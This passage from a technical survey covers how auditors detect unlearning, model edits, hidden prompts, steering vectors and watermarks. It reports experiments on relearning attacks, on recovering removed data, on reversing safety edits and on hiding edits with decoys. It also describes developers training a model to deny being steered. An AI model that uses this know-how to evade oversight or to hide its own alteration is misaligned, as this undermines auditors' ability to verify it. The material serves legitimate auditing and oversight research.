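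Probes can also overstate how much has survived unlearning. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained two reasoning models to stop a deceptive behaviour, then tested whether a probe could still distinguish two contrasting sets of prompts from the activations. The probe's accuracy was 93% to 99%, compared with 99% before unlearning. The paper takes this as a sign that the removal was shallow, and the activations had changed little in an early layer, though they had changed a lot in a late one. But the prompts themselves differed, so a model without any deceptive tendency might also represent them differently. When the researchers probed the original model for an internal sign that it was about to give in on a particular question, the probe did barely better than chance. They concluded that they couldn't tell from these activations whether such a sign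 had survived.

### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model a little further and measures how quickly the old behaviour returns, without having to interpret activations. If a few examples restore the model's knowledge of a whole subject, it probably still had most of that knowledge.

Xu and colleagues applied this test to several models and unlearning methods, using no more data for the extra training than the developer had asked the model to forget. In one series, they used gradient ascent to carry out 100 removal requests in a row on the model Yi-6B. They repeated this at three learning rates, from mild to aggressive. The last column of the table shows how far the model's activations had moved from the original model's before any relearning.

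| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | Retain-set accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | Movement of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 |

The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. An auditor who looked only at accuracy after unlearning would have thought all three unlearned models were ruined. Two of them recovered completely and scored slightly higher than the original on the forget set. The third never recovered, but it had also lost its other knowledge.

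The movement of the activations distinguished these cases before any relearning took place, but prompting did not. Jailbreaks, worked examples and similar methods couldn't restore the knowledge in models that had collapsed but were still recoverable, so a tester with access only to outputs could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. A common membership inference score was also misleading. In the third model, it fell from 70.8 to 26.1 after unlearning, then rose to 74.5 after relearning, although the model could still do almost nothing.

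Milder unlearning was no more permanent. After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent with a KL retain term at the lowest learning rate lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 71.0%. Relearning brought it back to about 77%. In the main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

Xu and colleagues did find one method that seemed to remove the target knowledge permanently while sparing the rest. It changes only the weights that matter most for that knowledge. In one run, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after relearning. However, the relearning data in that run was unrelated to the forget set, and the same paper shows that training on the forget set itself restores knowledge fastest. The researchers are therefore right to call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible". Retain-set accuracy also fell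 by 14 points, which a customer would surely notice.

A relearning attack that trains the model on the forget set may succeed only because the model learns the material afresh. The tester can check this by giving the same training to a model that never saw the data, but such a model may not exist. Training on unrelated material avoids the problem, because it can't teach the model the missing facts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model unlearned with RMU, which is strong evidence that the model had kept them.

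A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, since a longer or better attack might have worked. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) addresses this by attacking every model the same way, with five passes over 50 documents from the forget set and fixed settings. The results can rank unlearning methods by how well they resist that attack. The paper makes no claim about absolute resistance and notes that a stronger attack would recover more from every model.

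A relearning test can give much stronger evidence against a developer's claim of removal than for it. Running one also requires permission to train the model, which output-only access doesn't give. Xu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can reliably certify lasting removal and recommend combining tests of behaviour, relearning and internal changes.

### The risk in having both models

Many of these tests work best with the original model as a reference. But someone who has both the original and the unlearned model may be able to recover the data that the developer removed.

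*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang et al., 2025; later published as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*) demonstrated this for exact unlearning, where the developer retrains the model without the forgotten data. The retrained model's replies alone reveal very little about that data, but comparing its word probabilities with the original model's reveals more. Suppose that after a patient's name, the original model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.10 and the retrained model gives it 0.01. The tenfold drop suggests that "asthma" appeared in the patient's record, even if neither model would have output the word.

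The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. They gave an attacker the first half of each removed passage, or only the question for question-and-answer data, and counted how often the attacker reproduced the rest exactly. With Phi-1.5 fine-tuned on news articles, the attacker succeeded 0.4% of the time using only the retrained model, 10.1% using only the original and 22.4% using both. With Llama-2-7B, the rates were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%.

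They also created 1,000 artificial medical records and gave the attacker details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The attacker exactly recovered 14% of the removed records from the original model, none from the retrained model, and 21% using both models together.

Much of the danger therefore comes from the original model, which would leak data even if the developer had never unlearned anything. Retraining adds to the danger by showing an attacker where to look. The extra leakage was largest when the original had memorised the data moderately well, and shrank when it had memorised it more thoroughly. The models were also trained on the removed passages two or three times during fine-tuning, so these rates may overstate the leakage of a document that appeared only once among the trillions of words in a large model's training data.

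Simple defences didn't work well. Adding unrelated training data, up to ten times as much as the developer had removed, reduced the leakage only slightly. Adding random noise during retraining helped more, but enough noise to cancel most of the advantage of having both models left the retrained model barely better than one without the fine-tuning.

For hazardous knowledge, the original model is a more direct risk than a comparison between it and the unlearned model, because an auditor who wanted to know how to culture a virus could ask the original model. Wu and colleagues ran their attack on text from WMDP, but they used its general biology papers, so their results don't show how much hazardous detail a comparison could add.

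A reference model is just as useful as evidence despite this attack, but the attack affects how a developer should provide one. The attack needs token probabilities from both the original and the unlearned model, and an attacker can save the original's probabilities before the unlearning. A company that runs its own service can stop giving the public token probabilities and let an auditor compare the models under supervision. A company that has published its weights can't recall downloaded copies, so if it then releases a retrained version, everyone who kept the original will have access to both models.

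## Experiments on edited and steered models

Unlearning often changes weights throughout a model, so even an inspector with the original weights may struggle to interpret the difference. Model editing changes only a few matrices and follows a formula, so edits are unusually easy to interpret with the original weights. Steering does not change the weights, so the inspector would find no difference between them.

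### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues call their editing method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Adding the key k* and value v* to the lookup table W with as little disturbance as possible has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Ŵ is the edited matrix. The software finds k* by feeding the model 50 short random texts that each end in the subject's name, then averaging the activations at the name's last token. It finds v* by searching for the vector that makes the new answer most likely, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after a neutral phrase such as "Space Needle is a". The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the value the developer wants and the value W returns now. C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys already in the table. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, turns the update away from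 directions that many other keys share. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Λ is a column and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a rank-one matrix, meaning its rows are all multiples of the same row. For example, if W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) and the key is (1, 1), W returns (3, 3), but the developer wants (5, 2). If C is the identity matrix, so that it has no effect, the formula gives an update with the rows (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the edited matrix returns (5, 2). For the key (1, −1), the update adds zero, so the output for that key doesn't change.

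Researchers usually score an edit on three measures. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalisation is how often it does so when the question is reworded. Specificity is how often it answers unrelated questions correctly. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, ROME had an efficacy of 99.8%, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model, GPT-2 XL. The unedited model answered only 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly, so an edit could change many of its wrong answers without lowering its specificity score.

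If an edit is specific, an outside tester who never asks about the Space Needle will see almost no sign of it.

### Comparing the weights with the original

An inspector who subtracts the original matrix from the edited one gets Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, a rank-one matrix that may have thousands of rows and columns. Ordinary training would almost never produce such a difference, because each batch of examples changes the weights in many directions at once. Computers round the stored weights, so in practice the inspector would look for a difference very close to rank one.

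The difference also contains information about the edited subject. In the small example, both rows of the update are multiples of the key (1, 1). Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, used this to recover edits from three models. They mainly studied MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, and AlphaEdit, a related method designed to protect existing knowledge. Their procedure for MEMIT works as follows:

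1. Subtract the original matrix from the edited one. The rank of the difference is normally the number of edited facts, N.
2. Multiply the difference by C to undo the distortion that C⁻¹ introduced. The rows of the result lie in the space spanned by the N subjects' keys.
3. Run the original model on a list of candidate names to obtain their keys.
4. Measure how much of each key lies in that space, and select the N names with the highest scores.

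The method that used the models' weights identified 93% to 100% of the edited subjects on average after 10, 50 or 100 edits. A simpler method compared only the two models' token probabilities. It did well with a few edits, but after 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 it found only 45% of the subjects, compared with 99% for the method that used the weights.

To find which fact about a subject had changed, the researchers looked for questions that the edited model answered with much more certainty than the original model. On one benchmark, the right question was among the 20 best guesses at least 94% of the time.

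The procedure needs a list of candidates that includes the right names, which an attacker has to guess but an auditor can request from the developer. If a company says it corrected ten facts about ten medicines, the auditor can check that the difference has rank ten and that all ten medicines' keys lie in the recovered space. An eleventh edit would raise the rank. Sun and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators could check that an update contains only the corrections a developer has announced.

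They also show that a developer can hide the subjects by mixing the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the update, which still gives the real subjects their new values. In a test with 100 edits to Llama 3, a perfect search would have given the real subjects an average rank of 50.5. Their actual average rank was 50.8 without decoys and 394 with a fairly strong dose of them. MEMIT's efficacy was 95% without the decoys and 96% with them. A still stronger dose cut AlphaEdit's efficacy to 46%.

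According to their proof, the structure of the difference alone doesn't reveal whether a developer used decoys. But the rank of the difference stays the same, because the update still has to change N separate entries. An inspector could count the edits and catch a developer that had made more than it admitted, but might be unable to check what the edits were about.

### Looking for edits without the original

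*Has this Fact been Edited?* was an early attempt to detect edits without the original weights. It relied on the high confidence that editing produces. ROME optimizes v* to make the new answer as likely as possible, so an edited model often assigns that answer a higher probability than it assigns to facts learned in training. The researchers made 1,000 edits in each of 16 combinations of model, editing method and dataset. They trained a simple classifier on the model's 1,000 highest next-token probabilities and its activations at the end of a question.

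The strength of the trace depended on the editing method. ROME's edits clearly raised the model's confidence and made edited facts easy to tell apart from unedited ones in the activations. MEMIT's edits had the same effects, but weaker. MEND and MALMEN, which train a second network to predict the weight changes, left subtler traces. MEND also raised the model's confidence in unedited facts, which makes confidence a less useful sign of editing.

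The classifier also worked on a different version of the model it was trained on. An auditor can therefore make known edits to one public version of a model, train a classifier on them and apply it to another version, but still has to supply the facts to check.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, removed that requirement by trying to recover an edit's new answer from the edited weights alone. They made 600 known edits and saved the resulting matrices. They then inserted each matrix into the model, fed the model the same five meaningless tokens every time, and trained one layer to make the model output the new answer. On new edits made with ROME, the trained models gave the edited answer 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy fell only slightly for kinds of fact absent from the training examples.

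This method recovers "Paris" but not the question about the Space Needle. It also failed almost completely on edits made with AlphaEdit, with accuracies of 1.9% and 2.8% on two models. The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit doesn't make the new answer as prominent in the weights.

#### Reversing an edit

The researchers also tried to restore the original answers using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. They expected the edit to dominate the largest of these, because it has to override the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, the rows of the largest rank-one matrix pointed in almost the same direction as those of ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. They therefore removed the largest matrices from the sum and kept the rest, without using any information about the edit.

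The table shows the best result for each combination. A success means that the first token of the model's answer matched the original model's.

| Editing method | Model | Largest pieces removed from each edited matrix | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 62.9% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 54 | 74.8% |
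| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 54.9% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64% |

Removing an edit was easier than recovering the original answer. With 15 pieces removed, Llama 3 gave ROME's new answer just 6.5% of the time, but it gave the original answer only 80% of the time. The reversed model did about as well as the edited one on six general language tests.

An auditor without a reference model could use a reversed model as a rough substitute, but would have to decide how many pieces to remove. The researchers found the best numbers by comparing the results with the original model, which this auditor wouldn't have. For ROME, the choice hardly matters after about the first ten pieces, but for AlphaEdit the best number ranged from hundreds to thousands.

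The auditor also needs to know whether the matrix contains an edit. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces from the matrix and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same passage. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 with an edited matrix and 1.37 with the original. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. Edited matrices are therefore more sensitive to the removals on average, but the averages don't show how often an auditor would misjudge a single matrix.

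Deleting the largest pieces removes good edits along with bad ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse only chosen edits by shrinking individual numbers within those pieces. They made 100 ROME edits to Mistral 7B and reversed 50 of them. On one benchmark, the model then agreed with the original on 95% of the reversed facts and with the edited model on 93% of the facts whose edits they kept. With MEMIT on Llama 3, the figures were 47% and 49%. The method doesn't need the original weights, but someone has to identify the unwanted edits first. Anyone who downloads a model could also use it to undo a safety correction and leave the developer's other edits mostly intact.

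### Edits made with a hidden prompt

A company can change a model's answer by adding text to the user's question, without changing the model's weights. For example, it might insert a statement that the Space Needle is in Paris, along with a few demonstrations of how to use such statements. The user sees only the original question and the answer. Anthropic listed prompt modification as one of the methods for Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

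Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tried to detect these edits from the model's ten highest next-token probabilities. They trained a classifier on 1,000 questions with a hidden edit and 1,000 without. On a test set of the same size for Llama 3.1 8B, it detected 86% of the edits, and 80% of the cases it flagged were actual edits.

Those figures look better than they would in practice, because half of the test questions contained an edit. The classifier must have flagged about 21% of the ordinary questions. If only one question in 100 contained an edit, about 4% of the classifier's alarms would be correct. The ordinary questions also had no added text, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier can distinguish a false statement from a harmless system prompt that also makes the model more confident.

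The researchers also trained special tokens that make the model ignore whatever comes before them. When placed between the hidden text and the question, these tokens restored more than 80% of the original answers in several models. The most effective tokens were new vectors, which someone with inside access has to add to the model. The researchers also looked for ordinary tokens with the same effect, which a user could type at the start of a question.

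A checkpoint does not help auditors find a hidden prompt, because the prompt's text exists only in the company's software and in the model's input.

### Why steering leaves no mark in the weights

Steering also takes place outside the checkpoint. The software adds the scaled vector αv to the activation at a chosen layer and token, and the remaining layers process the changed activation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made this change about two thirds of the way through the model, at the last token of the prompt.

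The vector v has one number for each dimension of the activation, usually a few thousand, so it fits in a very small file that the serving software can load separately from the weights. A developer who wanted to steer every request could instead store αv in the model as a constant that the layer always adds, and an inspector could find it there. Keeping the vector separate also lets the company choose α for each request.

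A company can set α to zero for every request outside the target, which leaves the probabilities of the model's replies to those requests unchanged. Unlearning and editing rarely achieve this, because they change weights that the model also uses for other requests.

An inspector who can see the activations during a steered request has a much easier task. They can run the same prompt through the stored weights and subtract the resulting activations from the ones they saw. Apart from rounding errors, the difference at the steered layer is αv.

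Without this exact comparison, detection depends on how unusual the change looks. If Σ describes how activations normally vary, Fonseca Rivera and Africa's formula for the strength of the signal is

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Suppose v has length 1 and activations normally have a standard deviation of 2 in its direction. With α = 4, steering moves the activation by two standard deviations. A detector that allows 5% false alarms would then catch about 64% of steered requests, if it knew v and the average unsteered activation for the prompt. A vector of the same length would be easier to detect in a direction where activations hardly vary.

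### Training a model to report steering

The later layers process the changed activation, so a model could in principle report the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion weights to do this. In half of the training examples, they added a vector for one of 500 concepts, such as "London", and the correct response was to name the concept. The other examples included random vectors, runs without steering, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

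They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported steering in 95.5% of steered trials and named the right concept in 71.2%. Five of the seven models detected steering in at least 85% of steered trials, but DeepSeek 7B detected it in 50.0% and Llama 3 8B in only 43.3%. Before training, no model had exceeded 8.1%. No model reported steering in the unsteered trials, but each evaluation had 125 of those, so the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.

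Researchers trained these detectors on vectors computed as differences between average activations. Detection of vectors derived in other ways depended on how closely they pointed in the same direction as the training vectors. Gemma 2 9B detected 91% of the vectors from one method, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the training vectors, but only 1% of those from another, which had a similarity of 0.29. A developer who knew how an auditor had trained the detector could therefore choose a vector it would miss. Gemma also missed weak steering, detecting almost nothing when α was below 1 but more than 90% when it was 2.

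Detecting steering didn't help the models resist it, and the trained models were easier to steer. One test used vectors that pushed the models towards a specific wrong answer. After training, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma, and it also rose for the other four models tested. This was partly because strong steering made the untrained models produce nonsense, while the trained ones remained fluent and gave the wrong answer.

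The training had serious side effects. Gemma's scores fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a general knowledge test and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics problems. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. Reducing the strength of the added weights by a tenth recovered some of Gemma's ability without reducing detection. An auditor who asked a company to add such a detector would still be asking for a large change to the model under examination.

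### Reports without special training

Some models can report steering without being trained to do so. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that researchers might insert a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. A report counted as correct only if the model said it had detected something before it mentioned the inserted thought. This rule excluded cases in which the model started talking about the thought, such as bread, and then inferred from its own text that something was wrong.

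At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injected thought, none of the publicly released Claude models reported one. Some failures were odd, such as when the model received the vector for "ocean" and replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The result depended heavily on how the question was asked. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the vector. An ordinary user of a secretly steered service would be in a similar position, because they would have no reason to explain steering before asking for help.

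A model's answer can also differ from what its activations show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

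*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced some of this behaviour to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The experiments used successive versions of OLMo, an open model. Early versions often reported a vector whether or not one was present. Reports became informative only after preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and teaches it to favour one of them. In a follow-up experiment, after ordinary preference training, the model reported a vector 14 percentage points more often when one was present than when none was. After training with the preferences reversed, it reported a vector 22 points less often when one was present than when none was.

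Smaller changes, including steering, also had large effects on the model's answers to questions about steering. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. In another experiment, adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points.

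### Tampering with the words themselves

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) changed the text instead of the activations. Whenever one of 19 open-weight models wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and let the model continue from the altered sentence. Each model answered 100 simple questions with 101 different substitutes. Nobody asked the models whether anything was wrong, so the experiment measured what they mentioned unprompted.

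Cetoli measured the models' internal reaction to the substitutions by how predictable the following words were. For all 19 models, these words were less predictable than the words in an unaltered answer. This shows that the substitutions affected the models, but not that the models represented them as tampering, because an odd word in a user's question could also make the next words harder to predict.

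Fewer than 0.1% of the judged replies said that a word had been replaced, and no model exceeded 1.3%. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place. These replies usually explained the word wrongly, as a typing error by the user or a joke by the model. In one reply, a model apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

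Most of the replies also became repetitive or incoherent, so a human reader would have noticed the problem without a report from the model. A safety intervention is usually much gentler, and would presumably produce a weaker internal reaction and even fewer spontaneous reports.

### A model's report as audit evidence

Suppose an auditor asks a commercial model whether the company is steering it. Claude Opus 4.1's results give a rough idea of how informative the answer would be if the company hadn't interfered with the answer. The model detected about 20% of the vectors and raised no false alarms in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance of steering, a "no" lowers that to about 44%, and a "yes" raises it to at least 87%.

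The reported rates of "yes" answers depend on the vectors and strengths that Lindsey used, which were concepts such as "dust" and "poetry" at the strengths that produced the most detections. A developer trying to preserve the quality of its model's answers would prefer as weak a vector as possible. That vector might also represent a behaviour whose detection rate nobody has measured, such as giving less detailed advice.

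The developer can also control the model's answer by training it to deny being steered, telling it to do so in a system prompt, or switching off the vector when someone asks about steering. A company that trains its chatbot not to claim to have thoughts may also unintentionally make it less likely to report a vector. A model may also report steering that didn't happen. Lindsey found frequent false alarms in some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals.

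An auditor with inside access could measure how reliable the model's self-reports are by adding vectors to its activations on randomly chosen requests and comparing the reports with a record of what they added. But that auditor could also inspect the activations directly, without relying on the reports. Self-reports are therefore most useful as a lead. If a model with a known, low false-alarm rate unexpectedly answers "yes", that would justify asking the company for access to its live activations. Auditors shouldn't take a "no" as reassurance that the model is unaltered.

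### Where each intervention leaves traces

The experiments point to different places to look for each intervention. The table assumes that the developer hasn't taken extra steps to hide it.

| Intervention | Replies | Stored weights | Activations during a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Often recognisable to a classifier trained on both versions of the model | Changed, often in many matrices | Shifted, sometimes only in the middle layers |
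| Editing | Changed mainly for the edited fact and related questions | Low-rank difference from the original; sometimes detectable without it | Often distinctive for edited facts |
| Hidden prompt | Changed while the prompt is present | None | Affected by the added text |
| Steering | Changed when the vector is on | None, if the vector is stored separately | Contain the added vector |
| Watermark applied when choosing tokens | A pattern that a key holder can recognise | None | None, apart from the effect of the chosen words |

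To check a claim that a company never steers its chatbot, an auditor would therefore need evidence about the software that handled real requests.

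## Watermarks and who can check them

Like a steering vector, a text watermark is usually part of the serving software, so an inspector who has only the model's weights won't find it. The difference is that a provider adds a watermark so that someone can detect it later.

An auditor may want to know whether a provider's model wrote a particular text, or whether the provider watermarks its outputs as it claims or as the law requires. A teacher might ask the first question about an essay, or a court about a defamatory post. If detecting the watermark requires a secret key, only someone with the key, usually the provider, can answer either question.

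### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a simple and widely studied watermarking scheme in 2023. Before choosing each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then makes every green token more likely by adding a constant δ to the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability (Milis, Sander and colleagues, *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, 2026).

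Suppose δ is 2 and two tokens, one green and one red, are equally likely. The watermark raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%. If a red token instead starts at 99% and all the alternatives are green, its probability falls only to 93%. The watermark therefore mainly affects the output where several tokens are plausible.

Someone with the key can recompute the lists, count the green tokens in a text and calculate

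z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is how many of them are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A text written without the key should have about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the expected count.

With T = 200, γ = 0.5 and g = 130, the expected green-token count is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 = 4.24. Fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score this high. A 50-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens has a z of only 2.12, and about one unmarked passage in 60 would score at least that high.

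Editing weakens the evidence quickly because a token's colour depends on the token before it. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that a token and its predecessor both survive is 0.75², or 56%. The surplus of 30 green tokens in the example falls to about 17, and z falls to 2.4. If the colour depended on the three previous tokens, 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the signal would survive.

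The watermark in the earlier cat and dog example has a similar test. The key holder adds up −ln(1 − R) over the tokens in the text, where R is the number the key generates for each one. Unmarked tokens score 1 on average. Marked tokens score 1.5 on average if the model was choosing between two equally likely options, but only 1 if it had just one possible option. For 200 unmarked tokens, the total has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14. A marked 200-token essay with 120 choices between two equally likely options would score about 260, more than four standard deviations above that mean. A mathematical proof of the same length with only 20 of these choices would score about 210, which is too close to 200 to distinguish it from unmarked text.

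### One passage or a whole service

OpenAI's results for textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026, show the same pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI had set the detector to allow a 1% false positive rate. Detection was much worse for mathematics.

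These error rates are a serious problem for anyone judging a single passage. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, and textGrain marked ten of them. The detector would find about eight of the ten and wrongly flag about ten of the others, so fewer than half of the passages it flagged would be marked. Even a correct flag doesn't identify the author. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text can carry Claude's mark because someone asked Claude to translate or proofread it.

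The same detector is good enough to check whether a provider marks its outputs. An auditor could request 20 replies of 200 tokens each, on subjects that allow some freedom of wording. If the provider marks them, the detector should recognise about 16. If the provider doesn't, the chance of three or more false alarms is about one in 1,000. The auditor also gets the replies directly from the service, before anyone can edit them.

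This test is less convincing if the provider runs the detector. A provider could save every reply and report a watermark whenever a submitted text matches one. Adding human-written passages to the test would expose a detector that always reports a watermark, but not one that searches saved replies. Auditors who have the key can avoid this problem by running the detector on their own computers.

### Undetectable watermarks

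Christ, Gunn and Zamir proposed a strict definition of invisibility in 2023. A watermark is undetectable if no efficient test can tell a marked service from an unmarked one without the key, however the tester chooses the prompts. In symbols,

|Pr[D(Model, Gen) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Wat_k) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

D is any testing program that outputs 0 or 1. It can read the model's token probabilities and send prompts to a service, which is either Gen, the ordinary text generator, or Wat_k, the same generator with a watermark under a random key k. The security parameter λ sets the length of the key, and D must run in time polynomial in λ. The function negl(λ) shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in λ. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this definition for schemes with a public key.

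The left side is the tester's advantage from the earlier discussion of output-only tests, except that the tester here has limited computing power. Even with a perfect reference model, which auditors of other interventions often lack, the tester can't find the watermark.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir achieve this with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to any efficient program that doesn't have the key. Their scheme treats tokens as strings of bits. The model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1. The software then takes a number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u is at most p. With p = 0.7 and u = 0.4, it writes 1. Ordinary software draws u at random, while the watermarking software gets u from the pseudorandom function.

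The function always gives the same output for the same input, so the input must almost never repeat. According to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), the scheme leaves the opening of each reply unwatermarked until the text is unpredictable enough, then uses that opening as part of the function's input for the rest of the reply.

The scheme measures unpredictability by empirical entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) describes this as the number of random bits needed to draw the text. Suppose the opening ends once its empirical entropy reaches 60 bits. Each possible opening then has a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁰, so even in a million replies to the same prompt, the chance that two share an opening is less than one in a million. The detector isn't given the position where the opening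 ended, so it tries each possible one and checks whether the later bits match the function's outputs more closely than expected by chance.

An auditor without the key can't tell whether a provider has switched on an undetectable watermark. If a provider announced one and never used it, its replies would look the same to any feasible test. The auditor also couldn't find an unannounced watermark, such as one that uses a different key for each customer so that the provider can trace leaked text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude's watermark contains no information about users. With an undetectable scheme, outsiders without the keys would have to take a statement like this on trust.

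Undetectability has practical drawbacks. A short or predictable reply may never reach the entropy threshold, and then it has no watermark. In 2024, *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* reported that nobody had yet validated the scheme experimentally and that slow text generation might make it impractical.

The original scheme also requires the opening to survive intact, because the detector recomputes the function's outputs from it. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* builds undetectable and robust watermarks from codes that look random without the key but remain recognisable after some errors. These guarantees depend on unproven mathematical assumptions. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025), for instance, assumes that no subexponential-time algorithm can distinguish a certain kind of structured data from random data.

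### Searching for a watermark without the key

Many other schemes leave patterns that a tester can find without the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* describes separate tests for green-list watermarks and for schemes that fix the random choices in advance. Both tests rely on low-entropy text, which the model writes in nearly the same way every time. The previous tokens therefore stay the same, so the key produces the same lists or numbers each time.

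Suppose an auditor gets a model to write "I would like some" and then choose between tea and coffee, which it normally picks equally often. If tea is on the green list and coffee is on the red list, a δ of 2 makes the model choose tea 88% of the time. Changing "some" to "a" produces new lists, and the model may choose coffee 88% of the time. The auditor would see the difference in a few dozen replies to each version. A strong preference that keeps reversing after trivial changes in wording suggests a green-list watermark.

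The basic cat and dog scheme is even easier to find, because the model would choose the same drink every time. Sander and colleagues' TextSeal makes replies more varied by choosing between two secret keys at random for each token. But if the previous tokens stay the same, each key still selects the same next token. An auditor who asked for a colour 100 times in this way would see at most two colours, whereas an unmarked model might give six or seven.

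A provider can avoid these tests by switching off the watermark when the previous tokens are too predictable. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* also proposes this change, as a practical compromise between an ordinary watermark and an undetectable one. Failing to detect a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a provider doesn't use one.

In an experiment that Dathathri and colleagues published in 2024, Google tested whether its SynthID-Text watermark affected how users rated Gemini's answers. According to Anthropic's account, Google used the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unmarked model. It found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

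Users didn't notice a loss of quality in these experiments. But neither experiment tested for statistical patterns in the wording, so a tester using repeated low-entropy prompts might still have found them.

Since then, other large providers have adopted watermarks with similar aims. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text and reported that it had found no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests. OpenAI chose textGrain, which preserves the model's token probabilities on average over keys. According to Milis and colleagues, textGrain also limits how much randomness the watermark removes from the choice of words. This should make repeated answers a weaker clue, though it probably also limits the signal available to the detector.

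### Letting outsiders run the check

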